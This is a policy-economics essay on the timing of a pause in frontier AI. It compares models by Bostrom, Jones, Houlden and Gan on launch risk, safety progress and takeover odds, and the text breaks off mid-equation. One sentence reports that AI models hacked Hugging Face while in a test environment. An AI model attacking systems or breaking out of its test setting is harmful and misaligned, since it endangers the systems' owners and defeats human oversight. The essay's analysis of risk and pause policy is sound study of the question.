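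In the timing rule's terms, Amodei claims that g was close to zero in 2023 and is high now. If so, the fall in hazard is at least partly endogenous, because it depends on the models companies have built. A society that had stopped in 2023 might therefore have gained very little by waiting. The same reasoning could favor delaying the slowdown again until models are even more informative. Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months implies an answer, which is that the models may soon be too dangerous to learn from safely.

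A delay of a year or two is close to ideal if safety progress is very fast, but only a modest improvement on going at once if it is slow. Amodei does not estimate how fast the hazard would fall. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a calibration in which a year of safety research multiplies hazard by about 0.36, which is close to a g of 100 percent. At that rate, in the worked example, waiting one year achieves 72 percent of the gain from waiting until the best date, and waiting two years achieves 95 percent. At a g of 10 percent, the shares are only 23 and 42 percent.

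Other company leaders quickly agreed with the general idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk were also supportive, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies. Some employees had put the case more strongly in comments attached to the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give much-needed time to make AI development go well, but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

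### Weeks, years or a full stop

By the end of November, the disagreement was about how much delay to ask for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that the risk from AI development isn't fixed but depends on how developers and governments behave, and he believes it can be very small if they make the right choices.

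The most concrete proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project welcomes the idea but estimates that it would gain little time. If companies applied the longer waiting period to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

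The benefit of delay again depends on g, the rate at which hazard falls. If hazard falls at 100 percent a year, a five-month delay lowers the hazard of a step by about a third, and a four-week delay lowers it by 7 percent. At 10 percent a year, a five-month delay lowers it by only 4 percent.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. It would have the work resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

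Lifland and Amodei may disagree partly because they start from different estimates of the risk and aim to reduce it to different levels. The AI Futures Project's example puts the risk of takeover at full speed at 75 percent. Even if hazard falls at 100 percent a year, reducing that risk to 1 percent takes about five years. At 30 percent a year, it takes 16. Someone who starts from a lower estimate, or who would be content with a large reduction, needs much less time at the same rate of progress.

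The mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI developers to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares them to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50, and the 14-day waiting period amounts to slowing to 85. If the danger lies in the next step itself, slowing down only delays it. But stopping doesn't make that step safer either, unless developers come to see the risks more clearly or find a safe way forward in the meantime. Häggström and Amodei both need to explain how that would happen during a pause or a slowdown.

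## The case for going sooner because delay costs lives and benefits

Häggström's comparison makes waiting look almost harmless, because a driver who stops in fog loses only time. Waiting is dangerous in Bostrom's comparison, where a patient with advanced heart disease puts off a bypass operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon but may die of the disease first. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and illness, which a superintelligent AI might be able to cure. Many of the people it could save would die during a long delay.

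### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine might hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average remaining life when

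(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

If success extends the average remaining life only to 60 years, the cutoff for the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if those years are also twice as good. The cutoff also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter on the paper asked what would happen if only billionaires did. Even if only a tenth of humanity got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the cutoff would be 77 percent.

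The result means only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. Bostrom warns against reading it as a claim that a risk that high is acceptable. Comparing launching now with never launching also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk is lower.

### The best launch date for people alive now

In Bostrom's basic timing model, each person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 (2.5 percent) before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The chance p that a launch kills everyone falls at a constant rate g, like the hazard in the timing rule.

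Suppose society waits one more year. The fall in launch risk saves each person gp × 1,400 years of expected life, and people also get to live that year in the ordinary way. But a share m₀ of them die before the launch, and each of those loses (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years. The gains and the loss balance when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g).

Society should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it is not. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the level is 18.6 percent. Bostrom's results for several starting risks are:

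| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
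| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter who reran the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Binder's formula for the threshold is almost the same as Bostrom's. The main difference is that Binder uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction, 0.1 percent, while Bostrom uses a person's yearly chance of dying, which is 25 times higher. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, Binder's rule is to wait 39 years, until it falls to 1 percent, while Bostrom's is to wait about nine and a half years and launch at 19 percent.

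The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years, by contrast, hardly affects the timing. One commenter called it arbitrary and thought that a million years would favor launching at once in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. But even if success made people immortal, the threshold at 10 percent progress would only rise from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. When the gain is that large, people mainly want the best chance of living to receive it, so how long to wait depends on their death rate before launch.

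The 2.5 percent death rate is too high for the early years of a delay, since only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. People can still have 40 years left on average because most of them will die after decades at low risk, whereas Bostrom's model applies the same death rate every year, as if nobody aged. With a death rate of 0.8 percent in the formula, society should wait until the launch risk is down to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, that takes roughly ten years instead of eight months. Many people would still die because of a delay, but far fewer than the basic model implies.

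The average also hides large conflicts between people's interests. At the same rate of safety progress, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want the launch as soon as its risk is below 48 percent, while someone with a 0.1 percent chance should, for now, wait until the risk is below 0.3 percent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait.

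Someone who thinks that a full life lasts about seventy years and that more years add little would want to wait longer. Bostrom suspects that this view reflects the poor health that comes with old age, which the technology is supposed to remove. Even very ill old people tend to value more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

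### Discounting, better lives and caution

People may care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth 18. The cutoff for launching now rather than never then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. In his later models, Bostrom also assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life now and that people are averse to gambling with their lives. Each column of delays in the table includes the changes from the columns before it.

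| Risk now and yearly fall | Basic model | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Risk aversion | Risk at launch, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50%, falling 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50%, falling 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
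| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |

When safety progress is fast, none of these changes matters much. When it is slow, they can move the date by decades.

Discounting can work in either direction. If life after launch is longer but no better, a higher discount rate always means a later launch, because it shrinks the distant centuries that a launch could win more than the near decades that it could cost. But if life after launch is also much better, people who discount the future are impatient for the improvement to start. It follows from Bostrom's formula that impatience wins when life improves by a factor of more than

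1 + (m₀ − m₁)/g.

For a higher discount rate to shorten the wait, life after launch has to be at least 23 percent better if the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, and about 3.4 times as good if it falls by 1 percent a year. In Bostrom's tables for a life twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The same increase lengthens the wait from 21.9 years to 31.4 when the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 1 percent a year.

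A better life after launch can justify only so much risk. With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, people should wait while the launch risk is above 34 percent, however good that life would be. While they wait, their chance of reaching it grows faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this risk aversion with a curve from health economics on which twice as much life is only about 1.67 times as good. People who value life this way wait somewhat longer, but in most cases not dramatically longer.

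### People who do not exist yet

All these models take a person-affecting view, because they count only people who are alive now. The philosopher Thornley, who argues against such views, defines them as those on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when, or whether, that person exists. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* explains why many people feel torn about these views. If we decline to create someone who would have had a good life, no existing person is worse off, but that life could have contained everything that makes our own lives valuable.

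The case for going sooner is much weaker if future generations count morally. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if they do, even very long delays can be best when they make extinction less likely. But if adding happy people to the world is morally neutral, a main reason for trying to prevent extinction disappears, as EJT points out in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024).

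Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's count is too narrow even for people alive today, because it includes only their own years of life. Kulveit said they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was analyzing one of several moral considerations and wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks concern for children and grandchildren, which favors waiting, may roughly cancel out concern for parents and grandparents, which favors hurrying. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, which he may never write.

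Oliver Habryka objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive today is happy.

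Even a moderate concern for future generations changes the results a lot. A commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch is then about 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent, and their own life expectancy is still 1,008 years. Every delay in the basic table grows by at least four years. The 11-year wait is still a real sacrifice, since about a quarter of the people alive today would die during it at the model's death rate.

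### Launching at high risk

Some of the optimal launch dates in Bostrom's tables come while the risk is still very high. Even with risk aversion, launching is optimal in the model at a risk of 58 percent if the risk started at 80 percent and is falling by only 1 percent a year.

One commenter tried to show how bad such a bargain is. Bostrom says in a footnote that the launch risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. In the go/no-go model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a procedure that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the procedure monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children.

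Bostrom replied that the later models include much that the simplest one leaves out, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. Some people also object to the procedure because it leaves a few with everything and the rest with nothing. These distinctions are reasonable, but they don't address the point about future generations, which also applies to a 20 percent risk.

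The very high figures come from cases where safety progress is slow. In the model with risk aversion, it is never best to launch at a risk above about 4 percent if the risk halves every year, even if it started at 99 percent.

Death is also the worst possible outcome in the models. Another commenter argued that an AI aligned only with a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a serious possibility, the acceptable risk of a bad launch is lower than any of these figures.

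### Slower aging without superintelligence

If medicine slows aging without help from superintelligence, it makes sense to wait longer. In the basic model, halving the yearly chance of dying lengthens the wait from eight months to 6.6 years. Bostrom gives a more extreme example in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because that would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today.

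A critic complained that the paper never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in longevity medicine, which would greatly change the answer. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, as would progress in cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. He noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, but he gave no probabilities. His main results therefore apply to a world where superintelligence is the only way to live much longer.

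### Faster growth as the prize

In 2024 the economist Chad Jones studied a similar choice in which the main benefit of AI is economic growth. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In its simplest version, society runs a powerful AI for some number of years and then switches it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption grows quickly, but there is a constant yearly hazard of extinction. Society should switch it off when

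value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ hazard.

Surveys suggest that Americans value a year of life at about six times average yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent a year, society should run it until the multiple reaches ten. At a hazard of 2 percent, the cutoff is only five, so society should never switch AI on, because the multiple is already about six.

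The time the multiple takes to reach ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society runs the AI for 40 years, with a cumulative hazard of 0.40, or a 33 percent chance of extinction. If well-being can never rise more than a sixth above its present level, society stops after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. In effect, Jones derives the risk allowance from the benefits of AI.

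With that ceiling on well-being, even unlimited wealth overnight would justify a risk of no more than 14 percent, far below Bostrom's 97 percent. Most of the difference comes from longer life, because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does for people who are already rich. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality.

In the simple version of the model, the economy grows only while the AI is running, which overstates the benefit of AI. When Houlden adds 2 percent growth without AI, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in one case. Houlden also lets society pause first and use the time to make AI safer. In one exercise, AI brings 30 percent growth, and a six-month pause lowers its yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause did slightly more harm than good because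 it postponed the growth. Where it helped, it raised the value of the future by as much as 3.3 percent.

Houlden then looked for the best length of pause if the hazard falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause lowers a yearly hazard of 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The original results suggested that pausing was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept much of its value. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code. The program had looked for a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but had not checked very different lengths. That kind of search can stop at zero when a short pause is worse than none, even if a long one would be best. The corrected code finds that pausing is best in some cases where the original code did not. A pause of several years may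 therefore be worth the lost growth even if a six-month pause is not.

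## The case for building first and pausing later

Houlden's model, like Bostrom's basic one, assumes that the hazard falls with every year of waiting, whatever society does during that year. People who want to build first and pause later reject this assumption. They think researchers learn to make AI safe by studying strong models, watching how they behave in use and paying for experiments. On this view, researchers would learn little from a year of waiting before strong models exist, so society should save the pause until there are strong models to study. Amodei's remark that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little is a mild version of this view.

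If researchers can learn what they need from existing models, society can hold off on building stronger ones while they do the research, provided someone funds it. Only knowledge that requires stronger models is a reason to build them sooner.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

Bostrom develops the idea in a model with several stages. At first, nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines the term loosely, but it usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Researchers study weaker systems and have to guess which methods will carry over to AGI, so the launch risk falls at a moderate rate. Once AGI exists but before its wide release, they can test it, try out changes on it and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers use up the easiest improvements.

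In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away. If launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk, the risk falls as follows:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% |
| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 20.6% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 15.4% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 9.1% |
| Long tail | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

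At these rates, the first 1.3 years with the real system lower the risk by as much as six years of work before it.

Bostrom then looks for the best launch date, using the version of his model that includes discounting, better lives after launch and risk aversion. He first assumes that AGI will arrive in exactly five years, and then that society can choose to build it faster.

| Launch risk today | Best launch if AGI takes 5 years | Risk at that launch | Best launch if AGI can come sooner | Risk at that launch |
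|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 years from now | 2.5% | 0.3 years from now | 3.5% |
| 20% | 5.3 years | 8.2% | 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 15.4% | 4.1 years | 19.5% |
| 80% | 8.0 years | 20.6% | 8.0 years | 20.6% |
| 95% | 9.5 years | 20.9% | 9.5 years | 20.9% |

When AGI arrives on schedule, the best pause lasts a few weeks or months if the risk is low and several years if it is very high. The best pause is shorter if AGI takes longer to arrive, because the risk has already fallen by then. If AGI is 20 years away and the same rates apply, the best pause is never longer than 3.6 months.

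A society that can speed up should usually do so. Bostrom tries seven starting risks in each of the six scenarios where AGI is still years away, and launching earlier than the default is best in 34 of the 42 cases. In the table, a society facing a 20 percent risk would build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Speeding up doesn't make the best launch date earlier when the starting risk is 80 percent or more, because the burst alone doesn't lower the risk enough and society also needs the slower years.

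The burst explains the pause, but most of the hurry to build comes from impatience. At a starting risk of 20 percent, if society keeps the five slow years and still pauses for 1.3 years afterward, the risk at launch is 6.2 percent instead of 10.5. In Binder's model, where only humanity's long-run survival matters, five years of background risk add about half a percentage point, so the slow years are well worth keeping. They seem not worth keeping to Bostrom because 2.5 percent of people die in each of them and he discounts what comes later.

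### What the burst takes for granted

The rates and lengths of the stages are guesses, and they largely determine the answers. Across Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is very often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where one stage ends and progress suddenly slows. Assuming a two-year burst would often make the best pause longer.

In the model, the burst is also equally strong whether researchers have had 20 years to prepare or none. That seems to overstate the burst for a society that rushes. Methods for looking inside an AI system or testing it for deception take time to develop, and a team without them might get much less out of its first months with the real system.

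A more serious problem is that all the danger in the model comes at launch. Building AGI and experimenting on it in a laboratory for a year carry no risk in the model. But the AI models that hacked Hugging Face were in a test environment at the time. If training and testing a stronger AI use up some of the risk allowance, a society that builds early faces the higher hazard of today's methods for that part, however carefully it pauses afterward.

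In another version, Bostrom relaxes the assumption that everyone knows how risky the system is. The launch risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be any of the seven starting values, from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test every time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of r fails with probability r. At the rates above, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average estimate has dropped from 50 percent to 40. A pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which does better than any fixed pause. This is a better argument for a late pause than the burst, because researchers can't learn as much from testing a weaker system as from testing the one that society is about to launch. It requires a developer that would hold back a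 finished product after a failed test.

### Someone has to stop

A developer with AGI would have more to gain from launching than at any earlier time, and competitors would be close behind. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause for as long as its lead lasts, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months, which would cover the first burst in the table but not the year of fast progress after it.

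A longer pause would require government action, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. Work could move to secret or military programs, or computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive afterward. A temporary ban could also become permanent. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people less willing to pause again when it would help, which supports Bostrom's case for pausing later.

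The AI Futures Project is far more worried about AI than Bostrom is, but it also thinks slowing down is most valuable late, when smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance and moving fast is more dangerous. The group criticizes its own proposal for fixed shares of computing power because most of the extra time it would provide comes at fairly low capability levels.

Its international proposal, Plan A, takes the idea further. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, countries would let AI advance until the mid-2030s and pause when it outperforms top human experts. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. In their account, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, about the length of Bostrom's first burst. The group also favors an early pause, so it does not want to rush to the later one.

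### The same pause at different dates

If stronger models make safety research more productive, a late pause may seem better. Gan tests this by varying only when a company pauses in the 18-month scenario behind the proposed 1 percent cap, where the risk at full speed is 75 percent. The company stops advancing for 12 months and moves the computing power used for capability research into safety research, so safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. It then continues along the original path, a year late.

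Gan lets safety research become up to three times as productive by the end of the path, and lets up to half of what researchers learn at the start become useless by then because their methods don't work on much stronger models.

| Productivity at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
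|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

Pausing immediately is best when all early knowledge carries over, even if productivity triples. If knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, waiting two months gains only 0.03 percentage points. Waiting is clearly better only when knowledge fades and productivity triples. The best pause then starts in month 9.2 and lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

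Both are necessary because an early pause is so effective when knowledge lasts. With Gan's inputs, a pause at the start removes 89 percent of all later hazard. By month 9.2, capability has covered only 18 percent of its range, and safety research has become about 22 percent more productive. A pause at that point would remove 93.5 percent of the hazard still ahead, but not the roughly 6 percent of total hazard that comes before month 9.2. Total hazard would be roughly 12 percent of the original, compared with 11 percent after an immediate pause.

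Fading knowledge changes this, because the early pause then protects much less where the danger is greatest, removing only 67 percent of the hazard by the last step. A pause in month 9.2 removes 79 percent, because researchers learn more and forget less. If productivity doesn't rise, the later pause removes only 72 percent, which is too small an improvement to justify leaving the first nine months unprotected.

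Bostrom's burst is stronger than any in this test. The logarithm of the risk falls 11 times as fast in his first burst as before AGI, and nearly five times as fast over the whole 1.3 years. But the models differ more in where the danger lies. In Bostrom's model there is no danger until launch, so society loses no protection by waiting until just before then to learn. In Gan's model every step on the way is dangerous, and knowledge that comes late can't protect the steps already taken. The case for a late pause therefore holds only if productivity rises steeply, early methods become outdated and the intermediate steps are fairly safe. Anyone who thinks current models are already dangerous will find the last condition the hardest to accept.

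A monthly cap on hazard can change the best date for a pause again. Suppose productivity triples, half the knowledge fades, and regulators cap the combined hazard from all companies at 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause then meets the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Research during an earlier pause is less productive and can't make the final models safe enough, while a later pause begins after the hazard has exceeded the cap. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which lowers the risk by 43.2 points, less than an immediate pause would. With a cap of about 0.05, close to what the AI Futures Project suggests, no 12-month pause meets the cap, and an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

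### When to cut emissions

Climate economists made a similar argument in the 1990s. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) assumed a limit on the eventual concentration of carbon dioxide and asked when the world should cut emissions to stay below it. They favored modest cuts at first and deep ones later. Power plants and other equipment last for decades, so replacing them early is expensive, and money spent later costs less in present value. Oceans and plants would also absorb part of the early emissions, and clean technology would get cheaper. Wigley and his coauthors did not recommend doing nothing in the meantime, since someone had to develop the technology.

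The last reason is the argument for taking AI risk later, with emission cuts in place of capability steps.

Critics replied that clean technology gets cheaper because people build it. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, worked out how this affects the best timing of emissions cuts. If costs fall because of research, the best policy shifts some cuts from the present to the future, as Wigley and colleagues had argued. If costs fall through learning by doing, meaning experience with making the cuts, the best amount of early action can rise or fall, because cheaper cuts later are a reason to wait, but each cut made now helps make later ones cheaper.

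To illustrate both outcomes, suppose a society has to cut emissions by 10 units over two periods, and cutting Q units in one period costs Q². With learning by doing, each unit cut in the first period lowers second-period costs by 10 percent of their original level. The table compares this with an equally large fall in costs that happens regardless of early cuts.

| Value today of $1 of later costs | First-period cuts with no progress | If costs fall by themselves | If costs fall through learning by doing |
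|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| $0.50 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| $0.25 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

If costs fall by themselves, the society always cuts less at first. If they fall with experience, it may initially cut less, the same amount or more, depending on how much it discounts later costs. If it discounts them heavily, it leaves most of the work for later, so some extra effort at the start is worthwhile because it makes that later work cheaper.

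In AI, learning by doing would mean that each capability step teaches researchers how to make the next one safer. That would weaken the case for waiting and could reverse it. Progress from safety research on existing models also depends on what people do, but it favors waiting. Supporting building first therefore requires showing that safety progress depends on building more capable models, not just on what people do.

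### Time or experience

Decades of data on clean energy have not settled whether time or total production matters more in lowering costs. Under Moore's law, a common forecasting rule, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If costs drop 20 percent per doubling and production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 10.6 percent a year, so both rules fit the record equally well.

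This is roughly what happened with solar power. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules for solar panels and finds that they give similar forecasts if production keeps growing exponentially. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) reports the same for every data set studied so far, because production growth and cost declines have both been roughly exponential. It predicts that the rules will diverge once wind and solar mature and their growth slows.

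Wright's law and Moore's law differ on whether waiting alone lowers costs. If production stopped tomorrow, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict a fall of another 10.6 percent next year.

Wright's law probably overstates the effect of experience. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that if a curve is fitted only to production, it attributes any improvement from research spending to learning by doing. Experience also doesn't guarantee improvement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) notes that nuclear reactors have sometimes become more expensive as the world built more of them, although South Korea lowered its costs.

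The data on AI have the same problem. Over the past few years, models have become more capable, more people have used them, companies have spent more on safety, and time has passed, all at once. Even if everyone agreed that a given capability had become safer to build, the trend alone couldn't show how much of that improvement would have continued during a pause.

The parallel fails when an early attempt goes wrong. The builders of a disappointing solar farm lose money but still learn from it, whereas a capability step that ends in catastrophe leaves nobody to use the lesson. Goulder and Mathai's early action also reduces emissions while people learn from it, but learning by building a stronger AI model adds to the danger. The price of a solar panel is public, but nobody can observe the hazard of a capability step directly, so a society that built early in order to learn might not know whether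 it was learning enough.

### What would continue during a pause

Nobody seems to have measured what share of safety progress would continue without new spending or new models. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as learning from the study of models already in use. The other half comes from computing power set aside for safety research, with diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, doubling that computing power speeds up all learning by about a fifth, and using every chip for safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

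The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how much learning continues without computing power for safety research. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start of Gan's scenario and uses all its computing power to serve customers. The pause removes 10 percent of later hazard if a tenth of learning continues, 40 percent if half does, and 61 percent if nine tenths does. Keeping the usual 5 percent of computing power in safety research would remove 64 percent in all three cases. A pause is therefore a much more reliable way to reduce hazard if safety research continues.

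Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers who should give up computing power so that safety research can have more. If customers do, the company can keep its development schedule. If they give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, safety research's constant share of computing power can rise from 5 percent to nearly 15 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58 percent. If the company uses more of the same safety budget early, the risk falls to 51 percent, still without any delay.

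Using computing power for safety early works because knowledge gained at the start protects every later step, and because customers lose less while models are still weak. In this model, the ratio of computing power used for safety to that used for customers should keep falling over the period, unless safety research becomes more than about 3.2 times as productive by the end. Even a tripling of productivity is therefore not enough to justify leaving safety work until later, though many people would think it was.

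Slowing capability research is the other way to free computing power. It delays better services, but it also allows more time before each dangerous step for the learning that continues anyway. In Gan's main case, slowing down sacrifices less than the alternative if customers would receive less than 63.5 percent of computing power after the 18 months of development. The cutoff rises to 75 percent if three quarters of learning needs no dedicated computing power. If nine tenths needs none, the cutoff exceeds 100 percent, so slowing down sacrifices less whatever customers would receive. The more safety progress comes from time alone, the more useful delay becomes and the less there is to gain from additional safety research.

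The available evidence is mostly about the resources put into safety research. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate doesn't show how much slower safety progress would have been at 3 percent, or at zero. The AI Futures Project says some lines of safety research need a lot of computing power, which suggests that a purely passive pause would sacrifice some of that research, but it doesn't say how much.

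Gan's half also leaves out the dependence on new models that matters most to Bostrom and Amodei. Learning that needs no dedicated computing power may still need a stronger model to study, and may stop within a year or two without one. Researchers could get some evidence on this without building anything, by checking whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next, and whether work on older models keeps producing useful results after newer ones appear. If it does, a pause could be productive for longer than advocates of building first expect.

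## How a safe substitute limits what the allowance is worth

Research during a pause might make the next step somewhat less dangerous, and it might also produce a safety backstop, a way to get the same capability with almost no hazard. The prospect of a backstop affects how much risk is worth taking today, even if it is years away.

### A ceiling on the price of oil

The idea comes from energy economics. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, Nordhaus (1973) asked how fast the world should use up its cheap oil and gas, which depends on what will replace them. He defined a *backstop technology* as a set of processes that can meet demand from a virtually infinite resource base, though perhaps at a much higher cost than current technology. His main candidate was the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes.

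Nobody will pay more for oil than for a substitute that does the same job. If oil costs nothing to extract, its rent on the day it runs out therefore equals the substitute's price, P. Until then the rent rises at the rate of interest, r, so with the switch T years away, the rent today is

Pe^(−rT).

At Nordhaus's 10 percent interest rate, the rent is 8 percent of the substitute's price when the switch is 25 years away, and less than 1 percent when it is 50 years away. Because a substitute was coming, his full calculation for the non-Communist world gave a rent of only 18 cents on a barrel of Middle Eastern oil in 1970, even though oil was finite.

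A substitute has the same effect in the two-period mine. When the digging cost fell from $40 to $20, the owner sold 30 units in the first period at $70 and 20 in the second at $80. Now suppose that in the second period buyers can get a perfect substitute for $60. A unit of ore kept until then earns at most $40 after digging costs, or $20 in present value. The first-period rent has to match that:

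60 − Q₁ = 20.

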